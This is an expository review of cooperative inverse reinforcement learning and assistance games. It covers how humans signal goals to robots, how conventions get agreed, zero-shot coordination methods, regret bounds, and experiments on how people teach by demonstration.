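βᴴ must therefore grow faster than exp(κβᴿ) for the human's actions to stay informative. At b = 0.2, κ is 2/3. If a human who wants the tall shape is to place her block on top 99% of the time, βᴴ must be about 10 when βᴿ = 1 and about 1,800 when βᴿ = 10.

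Too much noise causes a similar problem. As βᴿ approaches 0, the literal robot replies almost at random whatever it believes, so a human who wants the tall shape gains little by choosing the top. βᴴ then has to grow faster than 1/βᴿ. At b = 0.2, her preference for the top is strongest when βᴿ is about 1.25.

The block game is good evidence against the literal robot but weak evidence that inferring goals helps. The pragmatic robot places its last block at the side whichever shape it infers, because the human has already supplied the block that differs. A robot that ignored the human and always placed a block at the side would do equally well.

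### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions. First, no action that is best for the teaching human under one goal is also best for her under another. Second, teaching costs nothing: for every goal θ and every action aᴴ that she might use to signal it,

max over aᴿ of Qᴼ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = Vᴼ(s; θ)

where Vᴼ is the oracle value and Qᴼ is the value of a pair of actions if the robot knows θ from then on. In other words, after her signal the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known her goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions.

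They prove that in an action-separable game, the teaching human and the pragmatic robot form an optimal equilibrium. The result holds in the limit where βᴴ and βᴿ both go to infinity, with βᴴ growing fast enough to preserve the separation. Because the actions are separate, the robot becomes certain of the true goal. Teaching does not reduce the reward, so the team then achieves the oracle value, which no pair of policies can exceed. The pair is therefore optimal, and every optimal pair is an equilibrium.

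Further rounds are unnecessary because neither player can improve on these policies. Similarly, Camerer and colleagues prove that in their model, once players at one step choose a pure equilibrium strategy (one without randomness), players at all higher steps choose it too.

The algorithm, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response* (PPBR), tests the conditions and finds the signals in the same pass:

1. Compute what a perfectly rational literal human would do for each goal.
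2. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief and its noisy reply.
3. For each goal, use these replies to find the teaching human's best actions.
4. Stop and report failure if two goals share an action, or if any of these actions rules out the oracle value.
5. Otherwise, return the list of actions for each goal.

When the human acts, the robot looks up the goal that her action signals and makes the best reply for it. The running time is proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|, so it is linear in the number of goals and in each player's number of actions. This excludes the time needed to compute the oracle values beforehand by solving an MDP for each goal, which may take longer than the planning itself in a big environment.

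The proof would also work for any other list of distinct signals that lose no reward, and a planner could find one by matching goals to actions directly. The block game has only one such list, because a top block would ruin the wide shape. When a game has several, the two players have to settle on the same one. The ladder lets them do so by starting from literal play, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare to a focal point.

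### Games outside the class

Requiring that teaching lose no reward rules out the sacrifices that first made CIRL interesting. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game about paperclips and staples, a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to signal her preference, so the team earns 51 instead of the oracle value of 51.02.

The game also fails the other condition. An action-separable game can't have more goals than human actions, but this game has infinitely many values of θ and only three human actions, so many values must share an action. The mechanic's game isn't action-separable either, because it has six tools and only two bells. The NP-hardness proof relies on games like hers, in which some goals must share a signal, so the fast algorithm does not contradict it.

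The ladder can still give a good answer when a game fails the test. One round also reaches the optimal equilibrium of the paperclips game, although the robot learns only a range for θ.

The cost condition can also be too strict. Suppose θ can only be 0.1, 0.49 or 0.9, with equal probability. The teaching human then uses a different action for each value, and the resulting pair is optimal. But PPBR would still report failure, because signalling 0.49 gives up 0.02 of immediate reward. The conditions are therefore sufficient for one round to be optimal, but not necessary.

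Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case where one action is best for several goals, which they call *split leverage*. The robot would then learn only part of what it needs from each action, and the method would have to extend over several steps. The assumption that the robot knows the goal after one step would no longer hold exactly, and the robot might have to weigh the value of learning more.

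Their evidence beyond the theorem comes from calculations for the block game, across a range of priors and values of βᴴ and βᴿ. The game has two goals, and each player has two actions at the point they analyse. They leave out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the stack, because these are very unlikely under either goal. Only one round remains at that point, so the calculations do not test how well the one-step assumption works in a longer task.

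The calculations involved no human participants, so they don't show whether a real user would place her block on top for the reason given in the model. To prefer that action, she would have to realise that a hypothetical literal robot makes fewer mistakes when it is more certain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is easier to steer even if its model of the human is wrong, but they have not tested this with users either.

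## Agreeing on what a signal means

A planner that computes an optimal policy pair chooses both policies together, as if the human and the robot had agreed beforehand what each action would mean, but usually they haven't. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems more natural, but pressing blue for the red object and red for the blue one is also an equilibrium. If she thinks the robot will respond to the blue button by fetching the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and a robot that knows this should fetch the red object. Either pairing gets her the right object every time if both follow it, but if she follows one and the robot follows the other, she always gets the wrong object.

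A pairing like this is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not resolve how two independent players would arrive at a convention, but called this an important subject for future research.

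### What a mismatch costs

In the optimal pair for the paperclips game, the human makes two staples to request 90 staples, two paperclips to request 90 paperclips, and one of each to request a mixed batch. We can call this the natural code. The reversed code swaps the meanings of two staples and two paperclips.

Suppose the robot follows the reversed code. If she makes two paperclips, the team ends up with two paperclips and 90 staples, worth 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ. One of each still leads to 51. She should therefore make two paperclips when θ is below 39/88, or about 0.443, and by symmetry two staples when θ is above 49/88. When the robot sees two paperclips, it infers a mean θ of about 0.22, so staples are indeed its best reply. The pair is an equilibrium, and its average total is

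2 ∫₀^(39/88) (90 − 88θ) dθ + 51 × (10/88) ≈ 62.489 + 5.795 ≈ 68.28

This is 0.99 less than the natural code earns, because outside the middle band she has to make the two items she values less.

Now suppose she uses the natural code and the robot reads it in reverse. When θ is below 41/92 she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is 2 + 88θ. The average is

2 ∫₀^(41/92) (2 + 88θ) dθ + 51 × (10/92) ≈ 19.26 + 5.54 = 24.80

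A human who cares only about staples ends up with two of them and 90 useless paperclips.

| Human | Robot | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural code | Natural code | 69.27 |
| Reversed code | Reversed code | 68.28 |
| Makes the two items she prefers | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Natural code | Reversed code | 24.80 |
| Reversed code | Natural code | 23.87 |

Her three actions can be paired with the robot's three batches in six ways. All six are equilibria, with average rewards between 68.28 and 69.27, so it matters little which code the players choose as long as they choose the same one. If she uses the natural code and the robot reads it in reverse, they lose almost two-thirds of the reward. If each player picked the natural or the reversed code by tossing a coin, they would average 46.6, less than if the robot ignored her. A robot that knows she uses one of these two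 codes should act on a signal of two staples or two paperclips only if it is at least 60% sure which one she is using. Otherwise it should make the mixed batch.

### Options that stand out

People often agree on a convention without discussing it, by choosing an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points*. If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize for matching, many choose 1, 50 or 100. This habit would favour matching colours in the button game, and Fisac and colleagues expect robots to need an account of it.

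A focal point works only if the same thing stands out to both players. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen respondents would give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where culture often determined what stood out. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

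The main analysis covers open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss-120B, so newer systems may share more of people's sense of what stands out. The analysis also measures agreement within a group, whereas an assistance game needs agreement between the person and the machine. Two models can agree perfectly on an answer that no person would give.

### Using only the rules of the game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied what players can do if no labels mean the same thing to both of them. In *zero-shot coordination*, players prepare separately and must cooperate the first time they meet. For example, two players choose from ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so players who aim for 1 match one time in nine and average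 0.11. Both can identify the tenth lever, so they can get 0.9 by pulling it.

The Other-Play algorithm finds choices like this by training each policy with a partner whose states and actions it relabels at random. It maximises

E_φ [ J(πᴴ, φ(πᴿ)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. If colours carry no meaning, swapping the two buttons is such a relabelling. Either pairing of buttons and objects then fails half the time, so Other-Play can't earn more than 1/2. The paperclips game comes out better. Her own two items earn reward, so no relabelling that preserves the rewards turns the natural code into the reversed one, and Other-Play selects the natural code because it earns 0.99 more.

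Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The top score is 25. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored 23.97 with those copies but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play, which here relabelled the card colours, raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with another training aid. Twenty members of a board game club each played with two bots, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

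Relabelling can leave more than one best policy. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice and happen to match the first time. They could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan guarantees another match without depending on labels, but the players will fail to match if one repeats and the other switches. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play can fail because of ties like this, and suggest that such ties may explain part of its shortfall in Hanabi. Adding a shared tie-breaking rule makes Other-Play optimal for the problem as they formalise it, but the rule is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. They conclude that the formal problem does not capture the aim of the research.

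*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that a method that avoids arbitrary conventions also has trouble with partners who rely on them. People rely on such conventions constantly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that when several objects remain interchangeable, removing arbitrary conventions doesn't tell the players which one to choose. Its solution is to use as the cue whatever both players are attending to.

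### Starting from literal behaviour

Players can also reach the same code if they start from the same simple model of behaviour and reason upwards from it. The hierarchy of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac starts from a human who acts as if she were alone. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start from a player who acts at random. Their agent interprets every past action as if this reference player had taken it, but plans assuming that future actions will come from the policy it is learning. They prove that a given reference policy leads to exactly one new policy, so two players who compute it separately get the same result. The new policy can then serve as the reference for the next level.

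In the paperclips game, two levels are enough to reach the natural code. At the first level, the robot treats the human's action as random and learns nothing from it, so it makes 50 of each item. The human expects this and makes whichever two items she prefers, as a literal human would. At the second level, the robot assumes she is literal, and she responds with the thresholds of the natural code.

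The same procedure doesn't work with the buttons. Pressing one earns her no more than pressing the other, so she presses at random when the robot ignores them, and the robot at the next level learns nothing from her presses. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) likewise attributes communication on the first attempt to messages that carry costs and to some intents being more common than others.

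Different ways of choosing a code can also lead to different codes. Suppose the blue button takes slightly less effort to press and the human wants the red object 70% of the time. The pair of policies with the highest reward uses the blue button to ask for the red object, while matching by colour uses the red button. If the human chooses the code by colour and the robot chooses it by reward, she always gets the wrong object, even though each has a good reason for its choice. Starting from literal behaviour carries the same risk, since it works only if both players start there. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compares people's conventions with those of artificial agents and finds that the number of reasoning steps alone does not account for the difference.

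### Explaining the code beforehand

If the players can talk before the game, one of them can explain the code. In the paperclips game, the instruction to the human would be to make two of whichever item she wants in bulk, or one of each if she has little preference. This assumes she remembers and follows the instruction, which becomes less likely as the number of actions and situations grows.

The robot can learn the human's convention instead. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play Hanabi, each with and without a written guide to conventions that human players use. The programs played with a bot that follows those conventions and scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 without the guide and 20.25 with it. An agent trained by off-belief learning averaged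 5.19.

The guide made no clear difference with bots trained on records of human games. Fable's average fell from 19.34 to 18.17, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 17.02 to 17.87. A written convention helps most with partners who follow it, so the robot has to know which convention its user has in mind. All the partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of effective coordination with people.

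Some of the programs also settled on conventions during play. One layout of a cooking game requires this, and pairs of separately written programs averaged between 120 and 218 points on it, depending on the model. The best average in an earlier comparison of four training methods was 23.

### Learning a code over many rounds

If the same human and robot play repeatedly, the robot can learn from the results that it has misread her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove how well two players can do this without agreeing on a code in advance. The players repeat the game of one action and one reply for T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a goal that can change each round. Unlike the robot in the 2016 definition of CIRL, this one can learn from the reward after each round. Without that feedback, a robot that read the paperclips code in reverse might never discover its mistake.

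Their measure of success is *assistance regret*:

α · max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the goals that came up. The second is what the team earned while learning. The factor α is 1 − 1/e, about 63%, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP. If the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the team earned 480, the team's regret is 0.632 × 800 − 480, or about 26. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the team eventually earns at least 63% of what the best pair would.

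### Why the human should change slowly and the robot quickly

If the human and the robot both adapt, they may never agree on what a signal means. Suppose they start with opposite pairings of buttons and objects, and each switches pairings after a failure. Both switch after the first round, so their pairings are still opposite, and the same thing happens every round. If only the robot switches, their pairings match from the second round on.

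Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build their algorithms on this division of labour. Before each round, the human's algorithm uses her past goals to choose a policy for each player, and she follows her own. She knows her goals, so she can work out how much reward any pair of policies would have earned. The robot doesn't know which policy she has planned for it. For each human action, it keeps a separate learner that tracks which reply has earned the most reward recently. The human does not react to the robot's mistakes, so the robot has a stable code to learn.

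The team's regret is then at most the sum of two main parts. One is the regret the planned pairs would have had if the robot had followed them perfectly. The other is the robot's *tracking regret*, which is how much worse it does than someone who knew the best replies for each stretch between changes of plan. Each change can invalidate what the robot has learned about an action, so it has to experiment again.

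The human's algorithm keeps the first part to about √T and changes its plan only about √T times. A good learner's tracking regret over p stretches grows in proportion to √(pT). With p ≈ √T, this gives

√(√T · T) = T^(3/4)

so regret grows at this rate, apart from logarithms and factors for the numbers of actions. Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. The factors matter too. With four actions each, the main term of the bound is 16 · T^(3/4) even without its logarithms and constants. That is more than T itself until round 65,536, so for shorter interactions the bound guarantees nothing. The players may learn faster than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

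### A shared code for announcing changes

The rate improves to about √T if the human can tell the robot about each new plan. Before play starts, the two agree on a random string of actions to serve as an alarm, and on a dictionary that translates other strings of actions into robot policies. Whenever her plan changes, she performs the alarm string and then the string for the robot's new policy.

If she and the robot each have four actions and play a million rounds, she needs 20 actions to send the alarm and four more to send the policy. The chance that she ever produces the alarm by accident is below one in a million. Her actions during those 24 rounds don't serve her current goal, so the team may earn nothing, but the robot then has the new policy without any experiments. Halving the average shortfall now takes about four times as many rounds, instead of 16 times as many. Ananthakrishnan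 and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, except by logarithmic factors.

The dictionary is itself a convention that the players must agree on beforehand, much like the tie-breaking rule of Treutlein and colleagues. It is an open question whether the players can reach the √T rate without such a convention.

### Goals that react to past play

Both guarantees allow the human's goal to change every round, but the changes must not depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with an example in which there are N goals, the human has only N − 1 signals, and the team earns 1 if the robot names her goal. For each signal, the robot can name at most one goal with a probability above 1/2, so there is at least one goal that it names no more than half the time, whichever signal the human sends. An opponent who has seen all the past play can pick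 such a goal in every round.

The team then averages a reward of at most 1/2 per round. The best fixed pair in hindsight fails only on the rarest goal and averages at least (N − 1)/N, so with ten goals the gap is at least 0.4 per round, however long they play. If the team is instead compared with 63% of the best pair's reward, the same argument gives a gap only if there are at least five goals, and with ten goals the gap is about 0.07.

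An opponent who always picks the worst goal is much harsher than a person whose tastes change with experience, such as a cook who wants salad after several days of soup. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of reaction, but learning may still be possible for milder ones.

### What the theorem asks of the human

The scheme requires little of the robot, which needs to know only its own actions and can use any learning algorithm with the best possible tracking regret. The robot's guarantee also holds regardless of how the human arrived at her policy, provided that she rarely changes it. If she always used the reversed code in the paperclips game, the robot would learn it from the rewards, and the average reward would approach 68.28.

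The human's half is a specific program that keeps a weight for every combination of her action and the robot's reply, occasionally draws new weights from a probability distribution that depends on all her past goals, and converts them into a policy using random numbers fixed at the start. She has to keep to that policy while the robot is still getting it wrong, and in the faster version she also has to perform the alarm string on cue. A person is unlikely to do any of this unaided. If she chooses her code some other way and keeps to it, the robot can still learn good replies, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the code is good.

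## Testing whether people teach as the solution predicts

The optimal policy pair of an ordinary CIRL game asks less of a person than Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' scheme does, but it still contains a prediction about her: she will give up some efficiency to teach, by the right amount and at the right moments. The prediction combines three claims, which need different experiments:

- People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A test needs two groups with the same task, only one of which has a learner.
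- The difference helps the learner. A test needs learners who watch both groups.
- People make the moves that the optimal policy prescribes. A test needs a computed optimum to compare them with.

There is good evidence that people change their behaviour and that learners benefit, but much less that the change matches the optimum.

### A model of showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, modelled the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. They start with a literal, Boltzmann-rational human, who produces a trajectory j with probability P_doing(j | R) if her reward function is R. An observer who takes her to be literal applies Bayes' rule:

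P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) · P(R)

The teaching human favours trajectories that make this observer confident of the right answer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she settles on the most convincing trajectory.

In a small example close to one in the paper's appendix, a woman starts in the bottom middle square of a grid three squares wide and two high. Her goal is either the top left corner or the top right. If it is the top left, she can go left and then up, or up and then left. Both routes take two moves, so a literal human has no reason to prefer either.

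Suppose the observer expects her to make each possible wrong move 10% of the time. If she goes up and then left, he is 89% sure that she wanted the left corner, because someone heading for the right corner would take that path after only one wrong move. If she goes left and then up, he is 98% sure, because that path would require two wrong moves. The teaching human therefore prefers the second path, by 49% to 44% at α = 1 and by 72% to 28% at α = 10. In the other 7% of cases at α = 1, she walks into the wrong corner, which can happen because the formula doesn't reward her for reaching her own goal.

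A CIRL human would count that reward. She would value the observer's accuracy only for the help it brings, so she would not make an extra effort to raise his confidence from 89% to 98% if he would do the same thing either way. People could fit this formula perfectly without playing a CIRL game optimally.

### Showing where the goal is

In the first experiment, 59 online workers moved around a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told all of them which goal was correct. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who would see their moves but didn't know the goal, would do on the task.

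For two of the goals, one route was more informative than another of the same length. One goal lay above and to the right of the start. Moving right first was less informative because someone heading for the lower right corner might do the same. People who were showing took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task (p < .001).

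This is clear evidence that people act differently when they have an audience. But a partner who watches someone reach the goal learns where it is whichever route they take, so the choice of route could hardly help him. A CIRL human would be indifferent between the routes unless her partner had to act before she arrived.

For the third goal, in the lower right corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups. Ho and colleagues noticed that people who were showing tended to swerve, defined as changing direction more than once. These people swerved on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the other group (p = .03). They may have been trying to suggest a straight diagonal line on a grid that didn't allow one. Since Ho and colleagues tested for swerving only after seeing it in the data, this result is weaker than the one about routes.

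### Showing which tiles are safe

In the second experiment, people could teach something that reaching the goal didn't reveal, namely which tile colours were safe. The grid had orange, purple and blue tiles, and each colour was either safe (worth 0) or dangerous (worth −2). White tiles were always worth 0, and the goal was worth 10. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. The showing group was also told that a partner would watch them and apply what he learned to a different grid, and that his points would be added to their bonus.

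People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Many of those who were showing made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, or looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
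| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant at p < .01. The formula predicts the loops because it doesn't penalize extra steps, so she can keep going back to repeat an informative move.

The incentives here were close to those of an apprenticeship game, since people earned their own points plus their partner's. But people lost no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps, and the two groups won about the same number of points (p = .80). The experiment shows that people teach when it takes only time. It does not show whether they would accept a loss in order to teach, as the human with θ = 0.49 does in the paperclips game.

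The teaching model fitted the showing group better than a literal model did, but it fitted people who were just doing the task worse. The teaching model is more flexible, so Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, reanalysed the data with a test that allows for its three extra parameters per person. They also used a better model of the teacher, who earns points for the task and a reward for correcting the observer's belief, and who plans how each move will change that belief. The extra parameters greatly improved the fit for people who were showing (p < 10⁻³⁹), but not significantly for people who were just doing the task (p = .15).

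People in the showing group varied a good deal. Their test statistics averaged 13.5, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and a single person needs about 7.8 to pass the usual threshold. Some of them probably behaved much like literal humans, even though they had been asked to teach.

### Paying to teach

In a further experiment in *Communication in Action*, teaching did mean losing points. The 80 participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers did so three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. People in the showing group had a partner who watched them and then said whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

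A teacher can jump repeatedly and let the observer count how often it works. She can also jump where a failure would mean landing on a red tile, a risk that only someone who believed the jumpers were strong would take. This second method works only if the observer thinks about why she jumped. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher whose observer merely counts outcomes, and she jumped more often than a literal human but didn't take more risks.

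People who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the other group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were more than two and a half times as high. So people give up expected points to teach, and they seem to count on the observer to interpret their intentions.

Teaching put few points at risk compared with what a right answer could earn. If the jumpers are strong, a jump over a red tile lands on it a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. The demonstrator gets 100 points more if the partner answers correctly than if the partner answers wrongly. Jumping therefore scores better on average than an equally short safe route if it raises the partner's chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

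Whether people taught the optimal amount is a separate question. In a CIRL game, the value of improving the robot's belief follows from the reward function and what the robot will do next. In Ho and colleagues' model, this value is a free parameter estimated separately for each person, so someone who teaches far too much could fit as well as someone who teaches the optimal amount. In this experiment, the teaching model also fitted better than the literal one for people who had no partner, though by a much smaller margin, so a better fit alone is weak evidence that a person is teaching.

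The instructions also limit these results. CIRL predicts that people will teach without being asked, but the showing group read "Show your partner that" on the screen, followed by the fact they were to convey.

### What learners gain

To find out whether the demonstrations helped learners, Ho and colleagues showed them to new participants. Those who watched someone showing which tiles were safe had 1.5 times the odds of judging a colour correctly as those who watched someone just doing the task. That would raise a learner's accuracy from 75% to about 82%, for example. In the jumper game, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled, although learners felt no more confident.

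Telling learners that the demonstrator was trying to teach them had much less effect. It multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.14 for the tiles and made no detectable difference for the jumpers (p = .90). Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrators did.

In the 2016 paper, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes a literal human, also recovered the values of the tiles better from people who were showing. Ho and colleagues had prevented the algorithm from assigning a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from someone looping between orange and blue tiles that those tiles earned points. Later researchers used the same demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

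A human observer could instead interpret the loops as an attempt to communicate. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people tend to see a movement as communicative if it is repetitive and unlikely to serve any goal in the outside world. The loops fit that description well. A robot can draw the same conclusion only if its designers let it consider the possibility that the human is teaching.

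### Comparing people with a computed optimum

Psychologists have compared people with an ideal teacher mostly in simpler tasks, in which the teacher chooses examples rather than actions. The standard model comes from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. Their teacher chooses data d to convey a hypothesis h, and the learner knows that she is doing so:

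P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Each line depends on the other, so a solution is a fixed point, like those in Fisac and colleagues' equations. There may be several fixed points, and Shafto and colleagues choose one by starting from a teacher who picks examples at random and applying the two lines in turn until nothing changes. Ho and colleagues' 2016 model has the same form but stops after one round.

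In one test, 18 students saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help a learner guess where it was. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will mark inside points near opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. The students' choices fit this prediction. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band nearest the edge.

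This is a close match, but one round of reasoning is enough to produce it. Even a learner who thinks the points are random can rule out more rectangles when two inside points are far apart, so a teacher who expects such a learner will also choose the corners. The experiment therefore can't show whether people reason all the way to a fixed point. Marking a point also brought no reward or penalty, so the students had no task of their own to balance against teaching.

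*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a harder problem, and people departed from the model. Each of 151 teachers saw three short patterns of orange and green beads and made one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. A learner would have to work out the patterns from the necklace alone. The model predicts that teachers will favour necklaces that few other sets of patterns could explain.

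The model described people's choices better than random selection from the valid necklaces did, but people's necklaces were simpler than the model's. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, for example, the model favours 1000000101, while people were more likely to make 0010010100, which presents the three patterns one after another from the left. Adding a preference for this order to the model gave the best fit. The preference alone, without reasoning about the learner, fit worse.

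Ham and colleagues then gave necklaces from both sources to 295 learners, without telling them where each one came from. On average, learners recovered only about one pattern in three, but they recovered more from the necklaces made by people than from the model's. The model's examples are optimal only for the learner it assumes, and real learners seem to read from left to right.

When people don't teach as the computed policy predicts, they may be teaching badly, or the computation may assume the wrong learner. The second case is a practical problem for robots, because people may plan their lessons for a human learner while the robot interprets them by a rule its users have never seen.

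### When people teach badly

People also teach badly, as most of the untrained teachers in Cakmak and Lopes's study did. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues identified one cause in *When teaching breaks down*. Adults in their experiment failed to teach beginners a simple task, though they were highly confident that they had succeeded. Aboody and colleagues compared these adults with a model of a rational teacher and found that they gave high-quality examples but did not address some of the hypotheses that beginners found plausible, because they didn't realise that beginners had those hypotheses in mind.

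The definition of CIRL excludes this mistake, because both players know the set of goal parameters Θ and the prior over them. A real user has to guess what the robot might think she wants, and she won't try to rule out a goal that hasn't occurred to her.

CIRL also assumes that both players see the same state. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a teaching game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceived things differently. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Demonstration may therefore be the more robust way to teach a robot whose cameras see the world differently from its user, unless the user needs to convey something subtle.

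### A pilot study with two robots

In the experiments above, the learner was always a person or an imagined partner. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which people taught a robot while working with it, as in a CIRL game. Twelve participants played the cooking game with two virtual robots, one that modelled the human as teaching and one that modelled the human as acting literally. Each game had three ingredients and two rounds, and participants saw the robot's move before choosing their own. They played four games with each robot, with 2, 3, 4 and 5 possible recipes respectively.

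The robot that expected teaching was more successful across all the games, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Each success rate for a given robot and number of recipes comes from only 12 games. If 9 of the 12 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 95%, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in the easier games. Because the advantage appeared at only one level of difficulty, it could also be due to something peculiar to the five-recipe game. Ruling that out would require a larger study with several sets of recipes at each level.

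The participants were also unusually well informed. Malik and colleagues told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. Ten of the twelve had a technical background. Ordinary users might not think to teach the robot, and the labels may have influenced the ratings, since a robot introduced as a student sounds more cooperative. The ratings are still some evidence that informed users can find such a robot comfortable to work with.

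The pilot measures how often the team made the right meal, which depends on both the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them. It has no group without a learner, so it can't show that people changed their behaviour. Malik and colleagues also don't report how often participants chose the ingredient that the optimal policy prescribes. The pilot does test whether a robot that expects teaching works better with people who know it expects this, and the results tentatively suggest that it does in the hardest version of the game.

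Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to "eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". Malik and colleagues take such remarks to mean that people naturally teach when they work with a learner. The remarks could also mean that people did not adapt to the robot they had. Acting alike with both isn't necessarily a mistake, since the best response to a literal robot can also involve teaching, as in the paperclips game. But someone who aims to eliminate recipes as fast as possible is trying to reduce the learner's uncertainty rather than to make the meal.

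Malik and colleagues call their study very preliminary and warn that people may find teaching harder in a longer task. Laidlaw and colleagues have since tested assistants with people in Minecraft, where tasks take many more steps.

### Keeping track of what the learner believes

In a longer game, the human's optimal policy depends on the robot's current belief, so a person who follows it has to re-estimate that belief after every move.

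The experiments on tiles and jumpers give indirect evidence that people can do something like this. The model that fits the showing group plans over an observer's belief as it changes from step to step. But the demonstrators got no response from their partners during the demonstration, so they never had to notice or correct a misunderstanding. A simple rule, such as "touch every safe colour on the way to the goal", would also produce many of the detours without any thought about beliefs. Ho and colleagues didn't rule out such a rule, because they compared their model of the tile game only with literal behaviour. They say they are describing the problem people solve, and leave open how people solve it.

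*Pedagogical learning* (2017) describes how people teach regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by listing strings that do or don't match. It reports that the examples came in clusters and that their order carried information. A teacher who tracks the learner's belief would produce sequences like this, because each example would depend on what the earlier ones had made clear. A teacher who had learned to change one detail at a time would also produce them.

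Brain imaging gives more direct evidence that some teachers think about what learners believe. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples for learners, and found that regions involved in reasoning about other minds represented the learners' beliefs. But Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, found that teachers sometimes plan around gaps in the learner's knowledge and sometimes use simpler rules of thumb, and that they adapt their approach to avoid mental effort.

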